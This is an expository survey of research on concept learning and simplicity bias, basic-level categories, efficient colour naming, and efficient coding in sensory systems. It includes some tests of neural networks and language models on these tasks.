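Boolean complexity measures a finished rule, but doesn't explain how someone arrives at it. Goodman and colleagues' Rational Rules model treats learning as a search for the most probable rule. A grammar builds each rule through a series of random choices: whether to add another alternative, whether to add another condition, and which feature and value to use. The probability of a rule is the product of the probabilities of these choices, so longer rules generally start out less probable. The learner then takes account of the examples:

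P(F | examples) ∝ P(F) e^(−bQ(F))

Here F is a rule and Q(F) is the number of examples it gets wrong. A higher b means the learner is less willing to dismiss examples as exceptions.

In one case, people see nine examples. A rule with one condition gets two of them wrong, while a rule with four conditions gets them all right. The grammar makes the short rule about 29,000 times as probable as the long one before any examples are seen, but its two mistakes divide its probability by e^(2b), so the long rule becomes more probable once b is above about 5.1. In the model, seeing the same examples again has the same effect as raising b, so a learner should begin with a simple rule that is roughly right and move to the exact one with practice.

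With b set to 3, the model predicts error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% for the six types. This matches the human order, even though the model can use the short formula for Type III. A likely reason is that "black" correctly sorts six of the eight objects in Types III, IV and V, so a learner who settles for it is wrong 25% of the time. In Type II, no one-feature rule does better than chance, so the learner has less reason to stop at a simple rule. Difficulty in this model therefore depends on both the length of the exact rule and which approximate rules are available.

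Goodman and colleagues also tested people on problems with too few examples to determine the rule. Their 47 participants saw three to six members of a species and two non-members, then classified all 128 amoebas that seven features can produce. Most people's answers were best explained by rules with one or two features. One person's answers matched a single-feature rule for 97% of the amoebas, even though that rule misclassified one of the five training examples and another single-feature rule fitted all five. People who prefer short rules evidently don't always find the best one.

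The model assumes a particular grammar. Piantadosi and colleagues compared several grammars, using 108 concepts and 1,596 online participants. Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. For each of 25 sets of one to five shapes, they guessed which shapes were wudsy and then saw the correct answers.

One candidate language had "and", "or" and "not". Another had only "not both", which can express all the same concepts but often at greater length. To express "circle or blue", for example, it has to mention each feature twice. For each language, the researchers used people's answers to estimate how readily people use each connective. They made these estimates from one sequence of sets for each concept and tested them on another. The comparison included only languages the researchers had written, so it could not discover a new one.

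The language that best fitted people's answers had more connectives than it strictly needed. It could also express statements about some or all objects, such as "there is another object of the same shape", but not about some or all properties. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that adults may have learned some of these connectives earlier in life. In *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a survey completed in 2022, Parab (2026) treats it as an open question which concepts are basic and which ones people learn.

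### When Type II becomes harder

According to *Pigeon category learning* (2019), people's strong performance on Type II is often considered the hallmark of rule use because the structure of the problem doesn't fully explain it. But the advantage depends on the kind of features. In *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* (1996), Nosofsky and Palmeri gave 288 people versions of the six problems with integral features, which are hard to perceive separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. In these versions, Type II was harder than Types III, IV and V. Goodman and colleagues note that rhesus monkeys also find Type II harder.

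The formulas are the same whichever features the experimenter uses, so their length alone can't explain this reversal. Exemplar models offer an explanation without formulas, in which people remember individual objects and classify other objects by their similarity to the remembered ones. Snoddy and Kurtz, in *What does a dimension that predicts nothing do to human classification learning?*, note that exemplar models account for the usual order through generalisation and selective attention.

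Each object in Type II differs in just one feature from three others, and two of those three fall on the other side of the division, so judging by overall similarity is misleading. Ignoring size solves the problem, because it leaves four combinations of colour and shape that are each entirely in or out of the group. When the features are integral, people can't easily ignore one while attending to the others, so they lose this advantage.

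The Rational Rules model also predicts the reversal when b is 1. At that setting the learner readily accepts approximate rules, which help with Types III, IV and V but not with Type II. Goodman and colleagues say this prediction could be an accident. Results on the six types can't show whether people store rules or examples, because both kinds of model can produce both orders.

The reversal also shows that the length of a description depends on the features a learner can use. People learn a boundary along one dimension, such as "taller than this", more easily than the same boundary rotated by 45 degrees, which combines two dimensions. A learner whose basic features were the sum and the difference of those dimensions would find the rotated boundary simpler.

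### Whether the preference is a human limit

The differences in difficulty between the six problems must come from the learner, because the objects give people no reason to prefer one type of rule to another. All eight objects occur equally often, so the mutual information between any two features is zero, whereas feathers and wings tend to occur together. Every type of rule also puts half of the objects in the group.

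Differences in difficulty need not come from limited mental resources. People may try short rules first because such rules have often worked outside the laboratory. The Rational Rules model assigns short rules a higher probability, so even a learner with unlimited memory would prefer them.

Mistakes in Feldman's task are better evidence of a limit on memory. People saw every amoeba with the correct answer before the test, so anyone who could memorise up to 16 answers in the time allowed would have made no mistakes on any concept. People did make mistakes, but fewer when a short formula could replace the list of answers. In Goodman and colleagues' task, memory would not have been enough, because people saw at most eight of the 128 amoebas. To classify the rest, any learner has to prefer some rules to others.

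A learner can prefer simple rules without being short of memory, as large neural networks do. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on rules for objects with seven two-valued features, using 64 of the 128 objects for training and the other 64 for testing. About 18 billion billion rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test.

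The networks did much better than chance when the correct rule was simple. They could represent very complex rules, but were far more likely to produce simple ones even before training, when their connection strengths were random. Starting with larger random connection strengths weakened this bias. The networks then still learned every training example, but made more mistakes on new objects when the rule was simple.

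This bias is useful only because many real patterns are simple. Averaged over all possible rules, the networks would do as badly as the random learner. People therefore share a preference for simplicity with very different learners, and it can help even a learner with plenty of memory.

The rules that are simple for the networks may still differ from those that are simple for people. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of a rule's 128 answers, rather than by the length of a formula. A 2022 study by Fausto Carcassi and Jakub Szymanik offers a closer comparison. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) reports that the study found a similar bias towards logical simplicity in networks trained from scratch on Boolean concepts.

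Wang and colleagues tested language models from 2024. They gave each model 20 examples of how an invented word was used, then asked about a new case. An example might say whether Alice, who had 3 of 10 apples, had "bnik" of the apples. Each word's meaning was a rule about numbers, and the researchers measured the rule's complexity by counting its operators. "Less than 5" has one operator, and "between 5 and 10" has three.

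| Model | Accuracy with one operator | Accuracy with five operators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-9B | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90% | 74% |

Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Average accuracy also fell with complexity in the other two models tested, but for Qwen2-72B, the largest of the four, the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. These models are from an earlier generation, and Wang and colleagues warned that newer ones might behave differently. A model that got every answer right would show no effect of complexity, so testing such a model would require harder concepts or fewer examples.

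The drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence of a simplicity bias than the experiments with random networks. "Between 5 and 10" has two boundaries to locate and "less than 5" has one, so 20 examples may leave any learner less certain about "between 5 and 10". Language models could also have picked up a human preference from the human-written text they were trained on, whereas the random networks were untrained.

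The choice of basic operations may be more specific to people than the preference for short rules. A learner that preferred short rules as strongly as people do, but had exclusive-or as a basic operation, could find Type VI easier than Types III and IV.

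## Basic-level categories and the naming of things

In the six learning problems, every combination of features was equally common. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that the features of everyday objects, by contrast, come in correlated bundles. Something that looks like a chair, for example, is probably good to sit on. They proposed that people make their main divisions between these bundles.

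The basic level is the middle level of a category hierarchy, and people name things at this level first. "Chair" is a basic-level category, with "furniture" above it and "kitchen chair" below it. A person learns little from knowing that something is furniture, because lamps and tables have little in common. Kitchen chairs have many features in common, but they share most of them with other chairs.

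### Attributes, movements, shapes and speed

To test this, Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects, with each student seeing names from only one level. Each name went to 20 students, and an attribute was kept if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. Another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when using each object. The table gives the average number of attributes and movements that members of a category share.

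| Hierarchy | Measure | Top level | Basic level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | Attributes | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| | Movements | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | Attributes | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| | Movements | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Fruit, apple, McIntosh apple | Attributes | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| | Movements | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |

Both measures rise steeply from the top level to the basic level and hardly change below it.

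Lists of attributes could reflect the words people know as much as the objects themselves, so the researchers also compared shapes. They traced outlines from randomly chosen pictures, adjusted them to the same size and overlaid them. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects from the same basic category overlapped more than objects that shared only a higher-level category. The researchers then averaged pairs of outlines. People could name 78% of the averages made from two objects of the same basic category, such as two cars. When an average combined two different kinds of vehicle and neither was still recognisable, people did no better than chance at identifying it as a vehicle.

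People also recognise objects fastest at this level. In one experiment, 45 students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. When they did match, students took 535 milliseconds for basic-level names, 591 for higher names and 659 for lower ones. In another experiment, people wrote down names for pictures. Some saw a set with two types of each object, which only lower-level names could tell apart, but they still used basic-level names 98% of the time. Most people could identify the objects by their more specific names when asked, so not knowing those names doesn't explain the result.

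### Typicality

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Most people would call a sparrow a more typical bird than a penguin. In 1975 Rosch and Mervis explained typicality by family resemblance, meaning that a typical member shares many attributes with other members of its category and few with members of contrasting categories. They collected attributes for 20 members of each of six broad categories. Almost no attribute applied to all 20 members of a category, but the five most typical members had many in common.

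People can oversimplify a category by thinking of it in terms of its typical members. Students in the 1976 study did this when they listed attributes that some members of the category lack. Rosch and colleagues suggest that comparing a new object with a typical one spares people from weighing each attribute separately. Which members are typical, however, depends on how attributes overlap among the objects.

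### Scoring a category by what it predicts

Rosch and colleagues measured categories by cue validity, which is high when features reliably indicate category membership. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed a different measure based on a guessing game. A player guesses the features of an unseen object, first without any information and then after learning its category. The category's utility is the average improvement in the player's score.

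Suppose the player guesses each feature as often as it occurs. If half of all animals have wings, the player guesses "wings" half the time, and so correctly guesses wings for a quarter of all animals. In general, the probability of correctly guessing that a feature is present is the square of its frequency. The utility of category c is

P(c) Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

where P(c) is the proportion of objects in the category, P(f) is the proportion with feature f, and P(f | c) is the proportion of the category's members with that feature. The sum covers all the features.

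Suppose a set of eight animals contains four birds and four dogs, each divided into two breeds of two animals. All the birds have wings, all the dogs have fur, and each breed has one feature of its own. For "bird", wings contribute 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and fur contributes 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The two features that mark breeds of bird contribute 0.1875 each, and the two that mark breeds of dog contribute −0.0625 each. The six contributions add up to 0.75. Since half of the animals are birds, the utility of "bird" is half of that, or 0.375.

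The same calculation gives 0.3125 for a breed. "Animal" scores zero because the player already knows every object in the game is an animal. The table shows what happens when an observer notices more features that distinguish the breeds.

| Category | One feature per breed | Two features per breed | Three features per breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird or dog | **0.375** | **0.5** | 0.625 |
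| One breed | 0.3125 | **0.5** | **0.6875** |

Gluck and Corter's full measure also counts correct guesses that a feature is absent. In this example, counting them doubles every score, so the order stays the same.

The best level for the same animals therefore depends on what the observer encodes, and also on scoring categories one at a time. With one feature per breed, "bird" and "dog" have a total utility of 0.75, while the four breeds total 1.25. Splitting a category can never lower the total, so an observer who could use any number of categories without extra effort would have no reason to stop at "bird". Comparing the average utility at each level has much the same effect as a penalty for each additional category, but Gluck and Corter did not measure such a penalty in people.

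Gluck and Corter tested their measure, category utility, on data from Joachim Hoffmann and Christian Ziessler, who had taught each person one of three artificial hierarchies of drawings. The hierarchies differed in how the drawings shared features. People responded fastest at the top level of one hierarchy, the middle level of another and the bottom level of the third. Category utility predicted the order of reaction times in all three when it included what someone learns from hearing that an object is not in the category. Cue validity favoured the top level in all three. In *Explaining basic categories*, Corter and Gluck (1992) also used category utility to predict the basic level in natural hierarchies.

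The basic level shifted when the experiment with drawings changed the structure of the objects, although the learners' capacities presumably stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the structure of the objects helps determine which level people prefer.

### What experts notice

One of the participants in the 1976 study had been an aeroplane mechanic. He listed many attributes for aeroplanes, while most people listed few, and the movements he described depended on the type of engine. He also pictured aeroplanes from underneath instead of from the side or the top.

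Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied this effect in 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, each with at least ten years of experience. The experts had two minutes to list the features of each category. The researchers counted a feature as new only if the person had not already listed it for a more general category, so "has wings" counted for "bird" but not for "robin".

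Outside their own field, experts added many more features at the basic level, such as bird or dog, than at the level below, such as robin or beagle. Within their field, they added almost as many at the lower level as at the basic level. About three-quarters of the lower-level features applied to only one of the four breeds or species in the test, both within and outside the person's field, so most of the experts' extra knowledge helped to tell the breeds or species apart.

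In their own field, experts also used specific names as often as basic-level names and recognised objects equally fast at both levels, so the basic level had not simply moved down. The result resembles the tie in the middle column of the table, where "bird" and a breed are equally useful.

The two groups differed in what they had learned to notice. General memory capacity can't explain these results, because each person behaved like an expert with one kind of animal and like a novice with the other. The animals can't explain them either, since the two groups responded differently to the same species and breeds. Rosch and colleagues expected the effects of learning to have limits, because at some point finer categories share nearly all their features: "Human knowledge cannot provide correlational structure where there is none."

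### Naming plants and animals across cultures

For the students in Berkeley, the basic level was "tree", "fish" and "bird". They listed 14 attributes for birds in general and an average of only 16 for particular kinds, such as sparrows. Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level to be "maple", "trout" and "sparrow", because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had found that the first plant names to develop in a language are usually at the level of "maple", which roughly matches the biological genus.

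Rosch and colleagues first considered whether the anthropologists were mistaken, since oaks and maples across North America overlap in tree shape, leaf shape and type of seed. Berlin replied that people who name plants live in one place and meet only a few species of each genus, so the differences they see are clearer. Rosch and colleagues concluded that plants and animals probably have two possible basic levels, and that city dwellers know too little to use the lower one. English has many one-word names for kinds of tree, fish and bird, which suggests that its speakers once used the lower level more.

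In 1997, John Coley, Douglas Medin and Scott Atran compared American students with Itza' Maya people in Guatemala. They asked how far a property, such as susceptibility to a disease, would extend from one group of plants or animals to a wider one. Both the students and the Itza' Maya made their strongest general inferences at the level of "oak" or "trout", and much weaker ones about all trees or all fish. The students therefore reasoned at a more specific level than the one they used to name things. They may have learned from their language that "oak" marks a biological kind without knowing much about oaks.

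Tversky and Hemenway note that researchers once thought different cultures grouped things arbitrarily, until studies of many languages found regularities. Barbara Malt's 1995 review, *Category Coherence in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, found that cultures substantially agree about how plants and animals group together, but that the uses and cultural importance of these plants and animals affect which distinctions people make. The agreement is evidence of real clusters in nature. Cultures differ mostly in how many of these clusters they name and how finely they divide them.

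### Colour names as efficient codes

Colours are a harder case because, unlike birds and dogs, they shade into one another. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested whether languages nevertheless divide colours efficiently. They used data from American English and from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips.

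In their model, a speaker has a colour chip in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out which chip the speaker means. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly imprecise, because people can't easily distinguish very similar shades. The vocabulary's complexity is the mutual information between the speaker's ideas and the words, and its accuracy is the mutual information between the words and the chips. The best vocabulary minimises complexity minus β times accuracy, which is the information bottleneck applied to words.

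If all the chips were equally common, three equally large categories would carry 1.6 bits, six would carry 2.6, and a separate word for every chip would carry 8.4. As β rises, more words become worthwhile. The best vocabularies form a curve of the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity.

To measure a language's inefficiency, the researchers found the value of β that fit it best. They then took the difference between the language's score and the best possible score at that value, and divided it by β. Inefficiency averaged 0.18, compared with 0.70 for a rival model that measured complexity by the number of common colour words. They also compared each language's colour boundaries with those of its ideal counterpart, using a measure that is zero when two systems are identical. The average difference was 0.18 for the information-bottleneck model and 0.47 for the rival.

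All the languages were close to the curve, but at different points along it. People with much the same colour vision can therefore use three colour words or eleven and be about equally efficient. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), by the same researchers, attributes much of the variation between languages to small differences in β.

The researchers chose β separately for each language to fit the data, so it is not an independent measure of how much its speakers gain from accuracy. But the same value of β had to predict both how many categories a language has and where their boundaries are, which makes a good fit harder to achieve. The researchers also used the naming data to estimate how often people need to refer to each colour, although they tested the model on languages left out of that estimate. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient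 coding* (2019) extended the approach beyond colour and found that names for containers are also close to optimal.

People may divide colours in similar ways even when they don't share a vocabulary. According to *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, the average speaker of the Hadza language named only 49% of 23 coloured tiles, and speakers as a group used about eight different terms for each tile. But when a speaker gave several tiles the same name, 74% of the time those tiles all fell within one colour category common in other languages. This is evidence that the boundaries between colour categories come partly from perception. The variation between speakers also shows that an average can hide the lack of an agreed set of colour names in a community.

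### Whether memory or communication limits the number of words

Adults know tens of thousands of words and could easily learn a few dozen more for colours, so limited memory is probably not why languages have so few colour words. The model of colour naming measures the information, in bits, that passes between two people, and communication could limit this even if each person had unlimited memory.

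*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with pairs of neural networks. One network saw a colour and sent one of 1,024 possible words, and the other used the word to choose between that colour and a different one. The networks had more than enough words to give each of the 330 colours its own name, and the researchers did not penalise complexity. Even so, in 60 successful runs the networks developed vocabularies close to the optimal curve and within the human range of complexity.

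The networks settled on vocabularies that did not work in every case. In one version of the game, the most successful pair chose correctly 98.8% of the time with a vocabulary whose complexity was 2.68 bits. The simplest vocabulary that Chaabouni and colleagues found with a perfect score had a complexity of 3.75 bits. When they let the networks use less sharply separated signals during training, the vocabularies became more complex and eventually inefficient. They concluded that efficient naming comes from using separate words and does not depend on human biology.

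Larger speaker networks developed simpler vocabularies. If limited capacity were what made vocabularies simple, the smaller networks should have had the simpler ones. The researchers suggest that a more capable speaker is better at finding ways to communicate with fewer bits. But the networks received colours as coordinates in a space designed to match human vision, so they did not have to learn which colours look alike to people.

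Communication alone may not explain why naming systems are efficient. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2024) reports that neural networks developed efficient, human-like colour names when they both communicated and learned from earlier generations, but not when they did only one of these.

People have produced efficient naming systems through learning alone, without needing to communicate. In a 2013 experiment by Jing Xu and colleagues, a person learned invented names for some of the color chips and then named all 330. Some of those answers were used to train the next person, and this was repeated for 13 generations. The first sets of names were random. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) reports that the later ones were close to the optimal curve.

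Individual learners therefore help to make colour names efficient, but not necessarily because their memories are limited. Each person saw only some of the chips and had to guess the names of the rest, so even someone who remembered every example would have needed a way to generalise.

### Names that AI models use

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether AI models that can describe images also prefer the basic level. They showed two small models 50 pictures from each of 565 categories and asked for the main subject "in minimal words". Llama 3.2 used the basic-level name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%. When the researchers asked the models to answer as experts on the object, these figures fell to 54% and 49%.

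This is modest evidence of a human-like preference. The researchers searched each answer for the expected word, so a synonym would have counted as a failure. They did not check whether the other answers were more general or more specific, so the drop under the expert prompt doesn't establish a shift towards specific names. The expert prompt also made the models use part of their 30-token limit to introduce themselves. Asking a model to play an expert doesn't teach it new features, whereas Tanaka and Taylor's experts had spent years learning them.

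Models trained on human writing could also have copied the names people use. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) found that GPT-4 grouped the same colour codes differently in English and Russian, reproducing some of the differences between speakers of those languages.

Imel and Zaslavsky tried to separate copying from a more general preference. They first gave 39 language models the 330 colour chips, mostly as red, green and blue values, and asked for English colour names. Many models used simpler naming systems than English speakers do, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to human naming. Larger models generally did better, as did models trained to follow instructions.

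They then repeated Xu's experiment with four of the better models. The words were invented, and the prompts called the numbers "features" without mentioning colour. Starting from random names, all four models developed more efficient systems, usually within about four generations. Gemini 2.0 covered the range of complexity found in human languages. Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with systems at the simpler end of that range.

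One possible reason is that the weaker models could not use so many examples at once. In the condition with 14 invented words, each prompt contained 84 examples, and most of the models immediately fell back on a few broad categories. If that explanation is right, a processing limit reduced the number of categories, as resource-rational accounts predict. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not have this limit.

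The invented words make simple copying less likely, but the models may still have recognised the numbers as colours. Red, green and blue values also describe light in terms of human vision. When the researchers used coordinates that match perceived differences between colours more closely, all the models did worse at English colour naming, probably because such coordinates are much rarer in text. The experiment therefore doesn't establish what categories a model would form with a camera that detected different wavelengths from the human eye.

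## How the senses encode natural scenes with limited neurons

The eye and brain compress what people see before they sort it into categories. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, cites estimates that the eye's light receptors collect more than 5 million bits a second, while people can take in only about 40 to 50. Many of the receptors' bits are redundant because neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness.

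In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons recode their inputs to remove redundancy while losing comparatively little information. This developed into the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural inputs as their limits allow. Redundancy is the unused fraction of a channel's capacity:

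redundancy = 1 − H/C

Here H is the information the channel carries and C is the most it could carry. Written English has 27 symbols, counting the space, and could carry 4.75 bits per symbol if all sequences were equally likely. It carries only about 1.4 bits, so its redundancy is about 70%. For natural images, Atick reports redundancy of well over 90%.

Barlow's code uses few nerve impulses for common inputs and more for rare ones. Suppose two fibres, A and B, lead into a relay with two output fibres. In 100 moments, neither A nor B fires in 80, both fire in 10, A fires alone in 9 and B fires alone in 1, for a total of 30 impulses. If the relay uses no impulses for the most common input, two for the rarest and one for each of the others, it needs only 21, and all four inputs remain distinguishable. One output fibre then fires whenever exactly one of A and B has fired. This is the exclusive-or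 relation from the six learning problems, and neither A nor B signals it alone.

### Matching responses to natural contrasts

The biologist Simon Laughlin tested efficient coding in the blowfly, in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (1981). He studied large monopolar cells, which receive signals from the fly's light receptors and respond to contrast, the difference between the light at one point and the average around it. Each cell has only a few distinguishable response levels. If a cell is too sensitive, all high contrasts produce the maximum response and the fly can't tell them apart. If it is not sensitive enough, low contrasts all produce much the same response.

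When noise is low, a cell conveys the most information by using every response level equally often. If a cell has four levels and each covers a quarter of the contrasts the fly encounters, its response carries 2 bits. If the levels instead cover equal ranges of contrast, and those ranges contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the contrasts encountered, the response carries only 1.47 bits.

For a cell with many levels, the best response to a contrast c is

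g(c) = g_max × (the proportion of natural contrasts below c)

The curve therefore follows the cumulative distribution of contrasts. It is steepest where contrasts are most common, so small differences between common contrasts produce noticeably different responses.

Laughlin measured natural contrasts by scanning dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, then recorded how the cells responded when a light suddenly became brighter or dimmer. The responses closely followed the predicted curve. Because the contrasts and responses were measured separately, Laughlin could not have made them match by adjusting an unmeasured penalty on resource use.

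### The retina in bright and dim light

The retina's output neurons, called ganglion cells, each combine signals from many light receptors. *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (Atick and Redlich, 1992) uses the statistics of natural scenes to predict how they should do this. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, from coarse to fine. The number of stripes per degree of vision is called the spatial frequency, f. In natural scenes, the power of these patterns falls roughly as 1/f², so coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones, which means that neighbouring points tend to be alike.

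In bright light, the best filter amplifies each pattern in proportion to its spatial frequency, f. Because the patterns' amplitudes fall as 1/f, they all come out equally strong. This process, called whitening, removes the correlations between neighbouring points. A ganglion cell can do it by adding up the light in a small central area and subtracting the light around it, so it responds weakly to an even surface and strongly to a spot or an edge.

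The same filter would work badly in dim light. Light arrives as photons, whose number varies at random. A count that averages 10,000 photons typically varies by about 100, or 1%, but a count that averages 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. This noise is about equally strong at every spatial frequency, so a filter that amplifies fine patterns mostly amplifies noise. A better filter averages neighbouring points, which loses fine detail but makes coarse patterns easier to see. In Atick's formulas, when light becomes 100 times dimmer, noise overtakes the signal at a spatial frequency ten times lower.

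Atick and Redlich calculated the best filter at several light levels, keeping all other settings the same. Atick found that the results agreed well with measurements of how much contrast people need to see stripes. The scene statistics are the same at every light level, so the best filter changes only because the noise does. But some of this noise is in the light itself, so even an eye with perfect neurons would have to average its input in dim light.

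An animal's environment also affects how it encodes colour. The pigments of a macaque's red and green receptors have their peak sensitivities about 30 nanometres apart, compared with about 90 in a goldfish. Atick attributes this difference to the ranges of light in forests and shallow water. The macaque's two signals overlap more, so the difference between them is weaker compared with the noise. Atick uses this to explain why the two species' ganglion cells combine colour signals differently.

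Recordings from ganglion cells only partly support whitening. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2016) found that the responses of 152 salamander cells to natural films were less correlated than the scenes, but still significantly correlated.

In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) compared how 172 cells of four types from two marmoset retinas responded to natural films and to random patterns, which have no correlations to remove. All four types subtracted more of the surrounding light during the films, as efficient coding predicts. But this whitened the signal significantly in only one type, and that type's filters whitened the films whether the researchers estimated them from the films or from the random patterns.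 Efficient coding therefore predicts the increase in subtraction better than its effect on the signal.

### Dividing bits between two signals

Rate-distortion theory gives a simple case in which limited capacity determines what a code leaves out. Suppose a sensory system has to describe two independent signals that follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, with variances of 16 and 1. It should make the total squared error as small as possible. Describing a signal of variance σ² with R bits leaves an average squared error of at least

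D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

Each additional bit therefore reduces the error to a quarter. The table shows the errors for several ways of dividing the bits.

| Total bits | Bits for the larger signal | Bits for the smaller signal | Error in the larger | Error in the smaller | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 0.06 | 16.06 |
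| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.5** |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.06 |

With two bits, the best code gives both to the larger signal and drops the smaller one. The errors in the two signals are then equal, so the code should divide any further bits evenly. With four bits, the larger signal gets three and the smaller gets one. A third signal with a variance of 0.25 would get nothing until the system had more than four bits. Signals enter the code in order of their variance in the environment, and a system with more capacity can encode more of them.

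### Which errors matter

That order depends on how the system counts errors. All three ways of dividing two bits convey two bits of information, so maximising information alone would not favour the larger signal. Park and Pillow (2026) argue in *Bayesian efficient coding* that maximising information is just one possible goal, and that others can lead to very different codes.

One of their examples is a multiple-choice question with four equally likely answers. One code always narrows the answers to two, which conveys 1 bit and lets a student choose correctly half the time. Another code conveys only 0.96 bits but lets the student choose correctly 80% of the time, because it points to the correct answer that often and to one of the others at random the rest of the time.

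Park and Pillow also reanalysed Laughlin's data and found that the fly's response curve matches the curve that minimises the average square root of the error better than the one that maximises information. On this measure, an error four times as large counts only twice as much.

The two goals predict similar curves. If the noise is small and equal at every response level, maximising information makes the slope of the curve proportional to the frequency of each contrast, P(c). Minimising the average square root of the error makes it proportional to P(c)^(2/3), so a contrast eight times as common gets four times the slope instead of eight. Both curves depend on how common each contrast is in nature, so the reanalysis weakens Laughlin's explanation that the cells maximise information, but not the link between the cells and the fly's surroundings.

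Some errors also do more harm than others. If an error in the smaller signal did 16 times as much damage as an equal error in the larger one, the best code would give each signal one of the two bits. If it did 256 times as much, the best code would give both bits to the smaller signal. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* recommends allocating a neuron's response range to values that are frequent or important for behaviour.

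Barlow considered a version of this idea, which he called the password hypothesis, in which sensory neurons detect the particular stimuli that trigger an animal's responses and discard the rest. He had noticed that a frog's retina is poorly suited to the tasks people use their eyes for, but some of its cells respond strongly to small moving objects, which a frog tries to eat.

Atick suggests that such detectors suit an animal with very specific needs, while an animal that has to cope with a changing environment does better to keep most of the information. Even then, removing redundancy can discard something useful. Barlow's example is the average light level, which a redundancy-reducing code tends to remove even though the pupil has to adjust to it.

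### Sparse codes for natural images

Whitening removes correlations between pairs of points, but an edge involves many points in a line. Atick suggests that the brain removes redundancy in stages, first between pairs of points in the retina and then in more complex patterns in the visual cortex.

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested a related idea called sparse coding, in which only a few neurons are active for any one image. Their program represented each small piece of a natural image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ. It learned the patterns and the weights aᵢ by minimising

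‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the image. S(aᵢ) penalises activity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to accuracy. The program learned small, oriented patterns that resemble edges and are similar to the patterns that activate cells in the primary visual cortex. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) cites this similarity as evidence that efficiency can produce the structure of early vision. These patterns suit a sparse code because a small piece of an image usually contains few edges, so most of the weights can be close to zero.

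The scarce resource may be impulses rather than neurons. Barlow pointed out that sensory areas of the cortex have many more cells than incoming fibres, which allows the brain to use fewer impulses. He compared this with writing, in which a few words can evoke a complex scene. Four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000 carry at most about 53 bits a second, while ten impulses a second, each from one of a million cells, could carry about 200.

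Sparse coding may also help explain how colours look. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) links sparse coding to the unique hues, the shades of red, green, yellow and blue that seem unmixed with any other colour.

### Common orientations and perceptual bias

Vertical and horizontal lines are more common than oblique ones in both natural and built environments. People are also better at detecting small changes in orientation near vertical and horizontal. If a code maximises information, the smallest change people can detect at an orientation should be inversely proportional to how common that orientation is. For example, if vertical is twice as common as some oblique angle, people should be able to detect a change half as large near vertical.

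*The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) compared this prediction with behaviour and brain activity. Both showed more accurate coding near vertical and horizontal, as expected from the orientations in photographs. Experience can shape this pattern, at least in animals. According to *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026), kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines later behaved as if blind to the other orientation.

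How often different orientations occur also affects what people think they see. In a 2011 study by Ahna Girshick and colleagues, people compared the orientations of different stimuli. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* reports that people's answers were strongly biased towards vertical and horizontal when the stimuli were uncertain. The researchers used these answers to infer what people expected before seeing each stimulus, and found that the expectations matched the distribution of orientations in photographs.

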